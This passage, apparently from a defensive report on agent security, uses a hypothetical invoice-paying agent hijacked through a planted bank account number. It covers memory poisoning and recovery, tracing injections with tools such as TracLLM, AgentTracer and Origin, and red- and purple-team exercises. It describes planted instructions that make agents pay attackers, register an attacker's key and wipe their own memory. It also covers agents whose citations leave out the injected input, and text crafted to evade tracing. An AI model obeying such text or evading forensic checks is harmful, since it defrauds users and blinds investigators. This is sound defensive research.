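2. Changed files and outside actions: restore the files from a clean copy, and ask the bank to reverse any payment.
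3. Issued credentials: cancel every key the agent held or created, since an attacker may have a copy.
4. Other agents: find out which agents and companies received the false number, tell their owners, and correct their records too.

Testers can then give the agent a genuine invoice from the same supplier and see which account it pays. Such tests are uncommon, and recovery was the rarest type of safeguard in the review by Truong-Le and colleagues.

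Deleting the original entry may leave many copies. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists places where they can remain: summaries, search indexes, conversation logs, lessons the agent has drawn from experience, and memory stores it shares with other agents. If the false number is in the supplier notes, a summary, an index and another agent's memory, deleting the note removes only one of the four copies. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) measures how complete a repair is against all the derived items that investigators have found, not only the first one reported. A repair can still score 100% while an undiscovered copy remains.

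Deleting every poisoned memory may not correct the result. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an agent that had stored the same false conclusion in three forms. Several repair methods deleted all three, but the agent gave the same wrong answer again. It recovered only when the researchers also replayed the affected part of the run with corrected information.

Some memory systems mark an entry as invalid instead of deleting it. This preserves the history but works only if the agent never sees the entry again. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave agents a memory containing a revoked company policy and its replacement. Two of the five memory systems tested, one with its default filter switched off, still returned the revoked policy. Agents using these two systems took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the agents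 to ignore outdated facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which fact was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent read them reduced the rate to zero.

Recovery also fails if an agent deletes too much. An invoice agent that erased all its supplier notes would pass a test of deletion but lose every supplier's bank details. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted malicious memories in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, then asked each agent in neutral terms to clean up. On average, the agents removed the planted content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. The best and worst combinations, at 93% and 21%, used the same memory system, so a buyer cannot judge recovery from that component alone.

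*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored from a checkpoint can repeat actions in the outside world unless the system recorded which ones had already happened. When Zhan and colleagues returned LangGraph's agents to a checkpoint, the agents reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. If the invoice firm restored its agent without such a record, it could pay honest suppliers twice.

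Li and colleagues also tested recovery directly, with 50 tasks that begin after the harm has occurred. In one, the agent has posted a file of sensitive employee data in a public channel and must repair the harm within a fixed number of steps. Human judges compared complete recoveries side by side. One agent drafted ten plans and used a trained model to choose among them. The researchers estimate that people would prefer this agent to the plain one 67% of the time. The comparison does not show what share of the harms the agents repaired, and some harm can't be fully undone, since colleagues may have read the post before it was deleted.

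### What tight limits cost

A containment result, like a prevention score, needs to be reported with a measure of how much useful work the agent still does. In Zhan and colleagues' test on a building with real lamps, pausing everything affected by a corrupted calendar left all six user questions unanswered, while blocking only the affected commands let the assistant answer five correctly. AIR's checks made harmless tasks take 44% longer for embodied agents and 40% longer for computer-use agents.

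Narrow permissions can also make an agent worse at its job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites one organisation's account of a year with internal agents, in which agents with too little access made decisions from incomplete information, while broad access let small mistakes have large consequences. This is a single anecdote, but the invoice agent has the same problem. It can't tell a false invoice from a real one if it can't read purchase orders, but it can be given read-only access to them.

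Approvals take staff time and attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and how easy they are to reverse, and requiring approval where an error would be expensive. Suppose the invoice firm pays 400 invoices a month and each approval takes a clerk two minutes. Approving every payment would take more than 13 hours a month. Approving only the ten that go to new or changed accounts would take 20 minutes, and the clerk would still see the false invoice, as long as the agent cannot edit the list of known accounts.

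## Reconstructing what happened from the records

To repair the damage, the invoice firm has to know where the false account number came from and where it went. Its investigator has four questions to answer, and each needs different evidence:

1. What action ran? The tool log records a call to the payment tool, and the bank's ledger confirms that the money left.
2. Where had the action's values appeared earlier? A text search finds the account number in the invoice and in the supplier notes.
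3. Which record did the agent cite? Its saved explanation may name a source for the number.
4. What caused the action? The investigator wants to know whether the agent would have made the payment without the planted line.

A complete trace can settle the first three, because they concern only what the records contain. The fourth concerns what the agent would have done without the suspect text. The most direct test is to remove that text and run the agent again, but this may not give an answer. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried it in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* on one harmful action by an agent in a simulated bank. They ran the agent twice with the suspect text and twice without it. The agent did not repeat the action in any of the four runs, so the test could not show whether the text was responsible.

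### What an agent's explanation is worth

Many agents write a short explanation before they act. The explanation is a record of what the agent said, but an investigator can't rely on it to answer the fourth question. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches whatever produced the action.

The sources an agent cites can be misleading too. Yun and colleagues had their agents list the inputs behind each action. Of 54 development runs with a planted instruction, four led to a harmful action that the researchers could link to that instruction. In all four, the agent's list for the harmful action left out the input containing the instruction, although two of the agents had cited that input at an earlier step. An investigator who relied on the final list would have wrongly ruled it out as a cause.

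Attackers can also manipulate which passages a model cites. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which five passages had led to a wrong answer. On one set of questions, the researchers had planted 88% of the passages it named. When the planted text also tried to steer the citations, that share fell to 50%. On two other sets, the share fell from 88% to 55% and from 77% to 37%.

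Explanations are still worth keeping because they provide leads. But the investigator should report that the agent cited the purchase order, not that the agent paid because of it.

### Sixty-four actions at a simulated bank

Even the third question, which record the agent cited, is easy to get wrong. Yun and colleagues tested how well language models answer it when assisting an investigation, using saved runs from AgentDojo's simulated bank. The agents in those runs used GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. Before each tool call, the agent had to write an explanation and cite its inputs by labels such as "in-3".

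The researchers selected 96 runs, half with a planted instruction, regardless of whether any attack had worked. They then used a fixed rule to look for one action and one value in each run, such as a payment and its recipient. They found a suitable pair in 64 runs, which became the cases.

Two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the evidence and had to determine whether the value occurred in the user's request, which earlier outside records contained it, and which of those records the agent had cited. A label such as "in-3" identifies a record only if something links the two. Each model therefore read every case twice, once with a table linking labels to records and once without. The tool log and the agent's explanation were the same both times.

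In rcase-001, the agent read a bill and then sent money to the account number in it. The saved citation for the payment was "in-3", which the table linked to the bill.

- Neither version of the evidence included the user's request, so a reader could not know whether the user had supplied the number.
- Both versions showed that the bill contained the number. The payment confirmation repeated it, but that came too late to be the source.
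- Only the version with the table established that the agent had cited the bill. Without the table, in-3 might have been the user's request or some other input.

In both versions, Sonnet answered correctly that the agent had cited the bill, but it had the evidence for this only in the second.

### Grounded correctness and justified abstention

The study's scoring separates these two answers. Let *H* be the set of earlier outside records that contain the value, *B* the set of labels in the agent's citation, and *m*(*b*) the record that the table links to label *b*. The records that the agent cited and that contain the value are

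*J* = *H* ∩ {*m*(*b*) : *b* in *B*}.

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets". In rcase-001, *H* contains only the bill and *m*(in-3) is the bill, so *J* also contains only the bill. Without the table, *m*(in-3) is unknown and the right response is to abstain. Some cases don't need the table. For instance, if no earlier record contains the value, *J* is empty whatever the agent cited.

Now let *v* be the answer that the supplied evidence justifies, which may be an abstention, and let *y* be the reader's answer. Each answer gets three scores:

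- Grounded correctness, *G*, is 1 if *y* matches *v* and 0 otherwise.
- Supported definite correctness, *D*, is 1 if *G* is 1 and the reader did not abstain.
- Justified abstention, *A*, is *G* − *D*. It is 1 if the reader abstained and the evidence really was insufficient.

An ordinary accuracy score would compare *y* with the complete record, including the parts hidden from the reader. By that standard, Sonnet was right about rcase-001 both times, but its grounded correctness was 0 without the table and 1 with it.

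### Correct guesses

In 28 of the 64 cases, the readers needed the table to answer the question about citations.

| Reader | Table | Justified abstentions | Supported answers | Unsupported claims | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

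Without the table, Sonnet should have abstained in all 28 cases but did so in only two. An evaluator who compared its answers with the complete record would have marked 22 of the 28 correct and missed the problem. Sonnet correctly identified every earlier record containing the value in all 64 cases, so careless searching does not explain the result.

Guessing worked because these agents usually did cite a record containing the value, in 24 of the 28 cases as the study's counts imply. But the same guess would probably have failed for the four harmful actions described earlier, where the agent did not cite the input with the planted text. Guessing can therefore mislead an investigator about a hijacked payment, even if it works for ordinary ones. A second reader may not help, since both readers made the same true but unsupported claim in 11 cases.

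Supplying the table raised Sonnet's grounded correctness from 26 to 49 of the 64 cases, and Luna's from 38 to 49. Agreement with the complete record rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. The main benefit, especially for Sonnet, was that guesses became findings that others could check.

Even with the table, both readers still got 15 of the 64 cases wrong. In the errors the researchers examined, the readers often named an extra record or abstained when they had enough evidence. A simple program that searched for the value and looked up the labels gave the justified response in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Without the table, the program correctly abstained in 28 cases. In the other 36, it correctly reported either that the agent had left out its citation or that no cited record contained the value.

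The program's score was perfect partly because the study used the same exact matching to define the right answers. The program would fail to match an account number written with spaces in one record to the same number written without them in another. But an investigator who only needs to know whether a particular string occurs in a particular record has little reason to prefer a language model to a search.

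The researchers also found that adding the agent's explanation and citations to the tool log did not help readers find the earlier records. Luna found the complete set in 60 cases from the log alone and in 55 with them added, while Sonnet found it in 64 and 63. With only the log, both readers correctly abstained from the citation question in all 64 cases, but when they also had the agent's explanation and citations, they made 27 and 28 unsupported claims.

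The study covers 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. Yun and colleagues removed the table on purpose, so the results do not measure how often real systems lose such links. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. With every task weighted equally, the table raised Sonnet's grounded correctness by 32 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 51. It raised Luna's by 14 points, with an interval from just above zero to 30.

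### From an output back to a passage

Other methods go beyond checking citations and try to find the source of an attack, each at a different level. In the invoice case, one might identify a passage in the invoice, another the log entry where the agent opened the invoice, and another the line of code that loaded it.

TracLLM and AttnTrace, both from Pennsylvania State University, look for the text that led to a suspicious output. The investigator supplies the output, the instruction the model was following and the full context, meaning all the text the model was given. Each method splits the context into passages, usually of 100 words, and returns those that contributed most to the output, five in most of the tests.

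Removing one passage at a time and checking whether the output changes fails if the attacker has planted the same instruction twice, because the remaining copy still works. In the TracLLM tests on long documents, this method found 13% to 18% of the planted passages. Testing each passage alone can miss planted texts that work only as a pair. In one test with such a pair, this second method found 14% of the planted texts, compared with 95% for TracLLM.

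TracLLM tests passages in combination:

1. It divides the context into groups, about ten if the investigator wants five passages.
2. It adds the groups to the model's input in different orders and measures how much each one raises the probability of the suspicious output.
3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats the test until only single passages remain.

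To reduce noise, it averages only the largest fifth of each group's measured increases. It also combines the results with those of the two simpler approaches.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this testing with attention weights, the numbers in a model that set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. It feeds the context and the output through a model and measures the attention from the output to each passage. It counts only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, because the rest are mostly noise. Several planted texts can also split the attention between them, so AttnTrace repeats the measurement on 30 random samples of the passages and averages the scores.

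The table compares the two methods on the same tests, using the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Precision is the share of returned passages that the researchers planted, and recall is the share of planted passages that the method returned. Each range covers three datasets.

| Test | Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction planted five times in a long document | TracLLM | 94–98% | 77–84% | 359–645 |
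| Instruction planted five times in a long document | AttnTrace | 96–99% | 78–85% | 19–44 |
| Five false texts planted in a document collection | TracLLM | 78–89% | 79–89% | 96–144 |
| Five false texts planted in a document collection | AttnTrace | 89–96% | 89–96% | 6–9 |

AttnTrace was at least as accurate in every test and more than ten times as fast. Recall in the long documents could not reach 100%, because an instruction split across two passages counts as two and each method returned only five passages.

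Most of these tests concern wrong answers to questions, not harmful actions. But Wang and colleagues also tested TracLLM on an agent that works with health records. They planted three malicious entries among the 50 that the agent retrieved from memory, and TracLLM found 98% to 100% of them. Removing the five entries TracLLM returned cut the attack success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%.

TracLLM is mathematically guaranteed to find the responsible texts only under two strict conditions. The investigator must ask for at least as many passages as there are responsible texts. The output must also appear either exactly when all of those texts are present or exactly when at least one is, which is not always true of real models.

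AttnTrace needs access to a model's internal weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not release. For closed models, it runs the saved context and output through Llama 3.1 8B instead. In one test with outputs from GPT-5, it found 92% of the planted passages this way. This is useful evidence, but it shows which text a different, much smaller model attended to, not what happened inside GPT-5.

Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method, AttnTrace, with planted text optimised to attract little attention. AttnTrace identified the text in every attack that succeeded. When they split an instruction into four pieces and scattered the pieces, recall was between 77% and 87% with five returned passages. Returning ten raised recall to between 88% and 98%, but more than half of the returned passages had not been planted.

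Neither method shows whether an attack took place. Somebody has to notice the bad output first, and a method set to return five passages will return five even if the model made a mistake without being attacked. Each method also works on only one output at a time. If the invoice agent used an account number saved a month earlier, the method should point to the supplier notes, and the investigator would then have to find the session that wrote them.

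### From a suspicious action back through the log

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a series of actions. In its example, an agent has to download a software release and upload it to a code repository, but the release page contains a planted instruction. The agent completes the user's task, but along the way it also registers the attacker's access key and later clears its own memory. No data passes between these steps, so a tool that follows only data will not connect them.

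AgentTracer takes the agent's log and one suspicious action, such as the clearing of the memory. It then works in four steps:

1. It finds the action in the log and cuts out the part between the action and the user request before it.
2. It reads the agent's saved reasoning to work out which information led to which tool call, and links the calls accordingly.
3. It uses the user's request and a set of general rules to work out what the user had authorised. It marks a call as misaligned if the operation, its target or its conditions fall outside that.
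4. It follows the misaligned calls backwards from the suspicious action. If they lead to outside material, it reports an injection, the log line where the material entered and the chain of harmful calls.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, 300 each from the benchmarks AgentDyn and InjecAgent. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs containing 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. AgentTracer identified an injection in about 97% of cases, and in 94% it found the exact log line where the injection entered. The table shows a separate comparison on 100 attacks.

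| Method | Entry line found | Attack steps recovered | Recovered steps that were part of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex, asked to investigate | 70% | 46% | 51% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94% | 54% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88% | 93% |

AgentArmor recovered more of each attack than the competing methods did, but almost half of the steps it returned were not part of the attack. The researchers had to rebuild some of those methods from published descriptions, so the original versions might do better.

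Every attack in the main test had succeeded, and AgentTracer received the harmful action as its starting point. On 100 logs without an attack, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as misaligned. But Yao and colleagues did not run the full trace on those logs, so it is unknown how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's own mistake to an injection. They report no absolute running time or cost, but they found that having a model analyse the whole history, instead of cutting the log down first, took 31% more time and 51% more tokens without improving accuracy.

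The method assumes that the attacker cannot change the user's request or the log. It also needs the agent's saved reasoning, which Yao and colleagues acknowledge may be unfaithful. To limit this problem, they use a statement from the reasoning only if it matches a tool call that ran. This confirms that the agent made the call, but not that it did so for the stated reason. In another set of 100 attacks, linking calls by chronological order instead of by the reasoning reduced the share of entry lines found from 91% to 74% and the share of attack steps recovered from 90% to 59%.

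The invoice attack could be a particularly hard case. When a user asks an agent to pay a bill, AgentTracer treats the payee and amount in the bill as authorised. A false account number in an invoice might therefore pass as part of the user's task, unless another rule limited payments to known accounts.

### From the damage back to a line of code

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) traces an attack through the application's source code. Its tool, Origin, looks for the function call that first brought the malicious content into the application. In one example, a user of the research assistant GPT-Researcher reports a false statement in a summary. The log points to the assistant's document collection but does not record which function loaded the document. The source code contains 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside data. The log rules out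 some of them, but 1,518 remain, and checking those by hand would take hours.

Origin starts from the source code and the developers' labels for functions that exchange data with the outside world or with the application's own memory and documents. In the tests, 2.4% to 8.9% of functions needed a label. Origin maps how data can flow through the program and sorts the functions by their role, such as recalling memory or assembling a prompt. After reading the log, the analyst can ask, for example, whether data from the document collection can reach a prompt. A second, narrower query returns the possible paths and the call where each begins.

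The researchers staged eight incidents in five open-source applications, and an analyst using Origin identified the right call in all of them. Building the map took between 6 and 111 seconds per application, and a set of queries took less than a tenth of a second on average. The researchers do not report how long the analyst's work took. Even when three existing code-analysis tools were given the right call and asked only to confirm the path from it, they succeeded in one of 24 attempts between them.

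Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%. The incidents also come from the researchers' own case studies, so they are weak evidence of how well an analyst unfamiliar with them would do.

Origin covers only applications whose code fixes the order of the steps. It excludes agents such as OpenClaw, whose model chooses each step as it goes. The invoice agent might qualify, since it always opens, compares, pays and saves. But Origin would identify the function that loads invoices, not the false invoice among the month's 400. To find that invoice, the firm would need a log of what the function loaded. If there is none, Cai and colleagues suggest using Origin's result to decide where to add one, so that investigators can find the document next time.

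### What to preserve before an incident

All these methods depend on records saved in advance. The table combines the studies' requirements and adds a last row for attacks that pass through memory.

| Record | What it is needed for |
|---|---|
| The user's original request | Checking whether the user supplied a value or authorised an action |
| The full text the model received | Tracing an output to a passage with TracLLM or AttnTrace |
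| Tool calls and results, in order | Establishing what ran and where its values appeared earlier |
| The agent's reasoning and citations, marked as generated text | Linking steps with AgentTracer and reporting what the agent said |
| The table linking citation labels to records | Establishing which record the agent cited |
| The source code of the version in use | Finding the entry point with Origin |
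| The model's name, version and settings | Running the same model again |
| Every change to memory, with its session | Connecting a payment to an earlier invoice |

The text the model received is especially easy to lose. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports for agents, points out that manipulated context may exist only briefly before or during a run. If a firm starts collecting evidence after the alert, the web page may have changed and the agent may have discarded its copy. The links between records can also be lost later, when someone exports a shortened log for an outside investigator. Yun and colleagues recommend including the table of labels in every such export and stating which fields are missing.

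How long a firm needs to keep its records depends on how long an attack can lie dormant. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that a six-month minimum retention period may end before anyone recognises a compromise that built up gradually. If an invoice puts a false account number into the supplier notes in January and the agent first uses it in August, a firm that deletes its logs after six months will have a record of the payment but not of the invoice that introduced the number.

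The records also have to be intact. AgentTracer assumes unaltered logs, and TracLLM and AttnTrace can't find a planted passage that is missing from the saved context. Real logs often have gaps. *SherAgent* (2026), which deals with attacks on ordinary computer systems, reports that traditional tracing cannot handle fragmented audit logs. Its system reconnects the fragments using details such as file paths and typed commands. An investigator could try something similar with an account number that appears on both sides of a gap, but the link would be a plausible guess because the logs wouldn't record it. Measuring trace completeness in advance would show the firm where it will have to rely on such guesses.

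*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes established practice for protecting records against tampering. Investigators compute a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, as soon as they collect a record. They then store the record where nobody can overwrite it and log every transfer. This reveals changes made after collection but not false entries that an attacker wrote beforehand, because the hash of a false entry is just as valid. The firm therefore also needs records from outside the agent's reach, such as the bank's ledger and the mail server's copy of the invoice. *FALC* (2026) catalogues what investigators can preserve and request, including evidence from outside the system under examination.

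Even if the firm saves the model's name and version, the provider may update or retire the model between the incident and the investigation without telling customers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* therefore calls for a way to certify which version was running, a capability it says investigators still lack. An unchanged model may also act differently when investigators run it again. The firm should therefore save what the agent read and did at the time rather than rely on recreating it.

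## Red-team and purple-team exercises

A firm can stage an attack on itself to find out whether its alerts, limits and records are good enough. Most of the tests described so far examine one part of the defence, and a program often judges the results. An exercise can test all the parts in turn against the same attack, including the clerks and analysts who have to notice it and respond.

### How an exercise is organised

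Some of the most detailed public rules for such exercises come from finance. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out how to simulate an attack on the live systems of a bank or other financial firm. A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that EU law requires significant banks to undergo tests of this general kind at least every three years. TIBER-EU covers whole institutions, so an exercise on one agent would be much smaller, but it could go through similar stages:

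1. Scope and rules: a small control team manages the test, and nobody else in the firm knows about it. The red team's written plan states which techniques it may use, which it may not, and how it will limit the risks. The invoice firm might allow false invoices but forbid payments to any account it does not own.
2. Threat model: specialists study who is likely to attack the firm, why, and by what means.
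3. Scenarios: each has a simulated attacker, a target and one or more "flags", the goals the red team tries to reach. If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a working password, so that the later stages still get a test.
4. Observation: the red team attacks for at least 12 weeks and logs everything it does, while the defenders work as usual.
5. Repair: the firm writes a plan that gives the cause of each weakness, the proposed fix, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing.
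6. Retest: the firm repeats the scenarios to check that the repairs work.

TIBER-EU tests do not produce a pass or fail result. They are expensive, and the ECB gives three years as the normal interval between them. That is too long to wait before retesting an agent whose model may change several times a year. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) recommends repeating red-team exercises, especially after a structural change to the application.

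*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) starts an agent's threat model with its intended use, its powers, the places where an attack can enter, and the worst possible outcome. If an agent can only draft payments, testers need a scenario in which a clerk releases a false draft, but not one in which the agent sends money by itself.

### From a report to a record of each stage

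A red-team exercise can end with the attackers' report, which lists the goals they reached, the routes they took and the fixes they recommend. TIBER-EU also requires a report from the defenders, which lists the actions they detected at each attack step and the matching log entries. The two teams then replay the attack together and hold a purple-team exercise on whatever still needs investigation, all within ten weeks of the end of the attack. An older edition of the guidance, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices*, only "highly recommended" purple teaming at this point. The 2025 update made it mandatory, according to A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS*.

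In its current purple-teaming guidance, the ECB suggests that the teams go back over five kinds of attack step:

- steps that left nothing in the defenders' logs
- steps that appeared in the logs but that nobody detected
- steps that raised an alert, which staff then mishandled
- steps that met an ineffective response
- steps that met a response which closed the attackers' route but did not keep them from their goal.

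The right fix for a missed attack step depends on whether the step left no log entry, was logged without triggering an alert, or triggered an alert that an analyst dismissed. Better alert rules, for example, cannot catch a step that was never logged.

The invoice firm could keep a similar record for its agent. In the hypothetical results below, the red team tried three scenarios.

| Scenario | Blocked | Logged | Alerted on | Stopped | Explained |
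|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False account number in an invoice | Yes, the agent refused | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes |
| False number saved in the supplier notes and used a month later | No | Payment only | No | No | No |
| Payment request from a compromised agent at the sister company | No | Yes | After two minutes | Yes, before the bank released the money | Yes |

The second scenario is the most urgent to fix, starting with logging changes to the supplier notes. The first also needs a fix, because the refusal raised no alert. The third caused no harm, because the alert and the stop both worked. A report that counted only hijacked agents would omit these findings and give the firm one success and two failures.

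The last column is the hardest to test fairly. In a TIBER-EU test, the defenders write their own analysis of why attacks succeeded, but under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Blue Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) they do so after receiving at least a draft of the red team's report. Seeing the draft first helps them learn from the attack, but their analysis then does not show whether they could have reconstructed the attack from their own records. To test that, the invoice firm would have to collect the defenders' account before showing them the attackers' log.

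### Announced and unannounced exercises

TIBER-EU tests are kept secret from the defenders because they are meant to show how well the defenders detect and respond to an attack. People who know an attack is coming will watch more closely, so an announced exercise would probably understate how long detection normally takes.

Secrecy has its own risks. Defenders who believe an attack is real may shut down a critical service or call the police. They may also catch the red team early, which leaves the later stages of the attack untested. If a clerk at the invoice firm spots the first false invoice and freezes the agent, the red team never finds out whether a number saved in the supplier notes would have led to a payment.

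The ECB therefore allows limited purple teaming during the attack phase, but only as a last resort and with the approval of the authority's test manager. In one form, "catch-and-release", the defenders report each suspicious event to the red team, which confirms whether it belongs to the test. If it does, the defenders can release the account or machine they blocked, and the attack continues. This can still show whether the defenders notice each step, but not how alert they are on an ordinary day. In another form, a war game, both sides know each other's goals from the start.

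Once the secret phase is over, the teams can work together openly with little downside. They can repeat an attack step by step while the defenders check which logs and alerts it produces, or discuss alternative attacks in a meeting with managers. The secret phase should come first because a scenario the defenders have just rehearsed would no longer surprise them.

### Where an attack dies out in a workflow

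An attack on an agent can fail at any of several steps, and the final output does not show which. Ghosh and colleagues, from NVIDIA and the AI security company Lakera, developed a method for identifying the step. The method is part of a broader framework in which one AI agent attacks a system in a sandbox, another evaluates the results and a third adds defences where the system proved weakest. They leave a further agent, which would oversee the whole system, to future work.

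The case study used NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, which writes reports from a user's documents and the web. It always searches first, then summarises what it finds, refines the summary with further searches, and produces a final report. If a tester puts a malicious document in the collection and the final report is clean, the model may have read the document and ignored the instruction. But the search may also never have returned the document, or a ranking step may have discarded it, and in those cases the clean report is not evidence that the model can resist the attack.

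Ghosh and colleagues remove this uncertainty with two kinds of probe. An injection probe inserts the attack directly at a chosen point, such as in the search results. Like a leg-up in a bank test, it starts the attack from a point that a real attacker might have struggled to reach. Evaluation probes then measure the attack's effect after each later step.

The tests covered 22 scenarios, 8 in which the user was the attacker and 14 in which the attack came from outside material. Each scenario had 21 attacks, each run five times, for 2,310 runs in all. Probes at three stages scored every run from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete success), giving 6,930 measurements.

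| Source of the attack | Mean score after first summary | Mean score in final report |
|---|---|---|
| Outside material | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| User | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The effect of planted material fell by more than half as the assistant refined its report, while attacks by the user did not weaken. A developer could conclude that the later steps partly protect against planted text, but that harmful requests from users need a check elsewhere, such as at the input. Testing only the final report would have shown that planted material did less harm than user attacks, but not that refinement had removed much of its effect.

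Some serious failures are not visible in the averages, since at least one attack run succeeded completely in 19 of the 22 scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues also tested a fix on a few scenarios in which the assistant readily added unrelated links or phrases. When they told the model at the final step not to add them, the mean score in those scenarios fell by about half, but at least one attack still succeeded completely in each.

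The scores are estimates. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 assigned many of them, choosing 0, 0.5 or 1, and on a sample of 99 final reports it agreed exactly with human judges 76.8% of the time. A mean of 0.17 could come from complete success in 17% of runs or half-success in 34%. The probes put the attack directly into the search results, so the scores don't reflect how hard it is for an attacker to get a document found. The assistant's tools could only read, so the study could not test harmful actions such as payments. It also did not measure whether the repair made the reports less useful.

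The probes show where an attack stopped working, which is more than most prevention tests show. A purple-team record also covers whether a person would have noticed the attack, which the probes do not show.

### What practitioners test and what they miss

Much red teaming of AI is narrower than a bank exercise. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of prompts for testing language models. Twenty of them described red teaming as searching the enormous space of possible prompts for ones that make a model misbehave. In this view, a good exercise finds many successful attacks, covers a wide range and uses few resources.

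Nineteen of the 22 tested only single exchanges, in which the tester sends one prompt and judges one reply. One who studied longer conversations found that a model may fulfill a request it would refuse if asked openly when the user hides the purpose over several turns. Someone testing an agent would leave a similar gap if they tested one invoice and never checked what happens when the agent later uses its supplier notes.

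Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that testers also tended to overlook where people would use the model and who might be harmed. Those who reused an existing collection usually adopted its definition of harm. None of the 22 had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science. Testers of the invoice agent would make the same mistake if they left out the accounts clerks, who know which unusual-looking invoices are routine.

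Several interviewees complained that prompts in well-known collections were near-copies of one another. One said that most entries in a collection of more than 100 harmful actions were rewordings of the same actions. Testers also doubted their automated judges, which could score the same prompt differently at different times, but could not easily do without them. One tester had run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Eight of the 22 interviewees used some human evaluation.

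These interviews are only indirect evidence about agents, because the researchers recruited people who worked on language and excluded work on security exploits and code generation. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students, and only three came from industry, where companies often keep their red teaming confidential. Company exercises may be broader than the interviews suggest.

### When more successful attacks do not help

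Near-copies of attacks would matter less if a larger collection still produced a safer agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this with automated red teams. It uses "purple-teaming" for a process in which a program finds successful attacks and the developer then trains the agent to resist them. No human defenders take part, and nobody measures alerts or logs.

Two existing attack finders, RL-Hammer and PISmith, were compared on the same 560 scenarios from the AgentDyn benchmark, against agents built on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each attack finder is a language model that learns by trial and error, earning a reward whenever the text it plants makes the target agent do what the attacker wants.

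He and colleagues then used each collection of successful attacks to train a fresh copy of the agent in one of two ways. With reward training, the agent earned a reward for completing the user's task without obeying the attacker. With imitation training, it learned to take the actions it would have taken without the attack.

To see whether the training had worked, they tested the agents on 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three kinds of attack that had not been used in training. One was a fixed set, and the other two were adaptive searches that could make about 250 attempts per scenario. The last two columns of the table give the share of scenarios breached by the most successful of the three. The bottom row for each model shows PIPETTE, the researchers' own attack finder.

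| Agent's model | Attack finder | Training scenarios breached | Attacks collected | Breached after reward training | Breached after imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.5% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.2% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
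| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.3% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.1% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith was a much better red team than RL-Hammer by the usual measure, breaching twice as many training scenarios and collecting two-thirds more attacks. But the agent that received reward training on PISmith's attacks was easier to attack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's, with 47.5% of scenarios breached compared with 27.5%. PISmith's larger collections produced a less robust agent in three of the four comparisons and a slightly more robust one in the fourth.

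These differences are small in absolute terms. Out of 40 scenarios, the two agents differ by only one or two in three comparisons, and the largest difference is eight. The results are therefore weak evidence that extra attacks make an agent worse, but they are no evidence that the extra attacks PISmith found made it better.

### Many attacks, few strategies

He et al. suspected that the two attack finders had discovered a few strategies that worked and then kept rewording them. Both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by changing phrases or adding irrelevant text while exploiting the same weakness.

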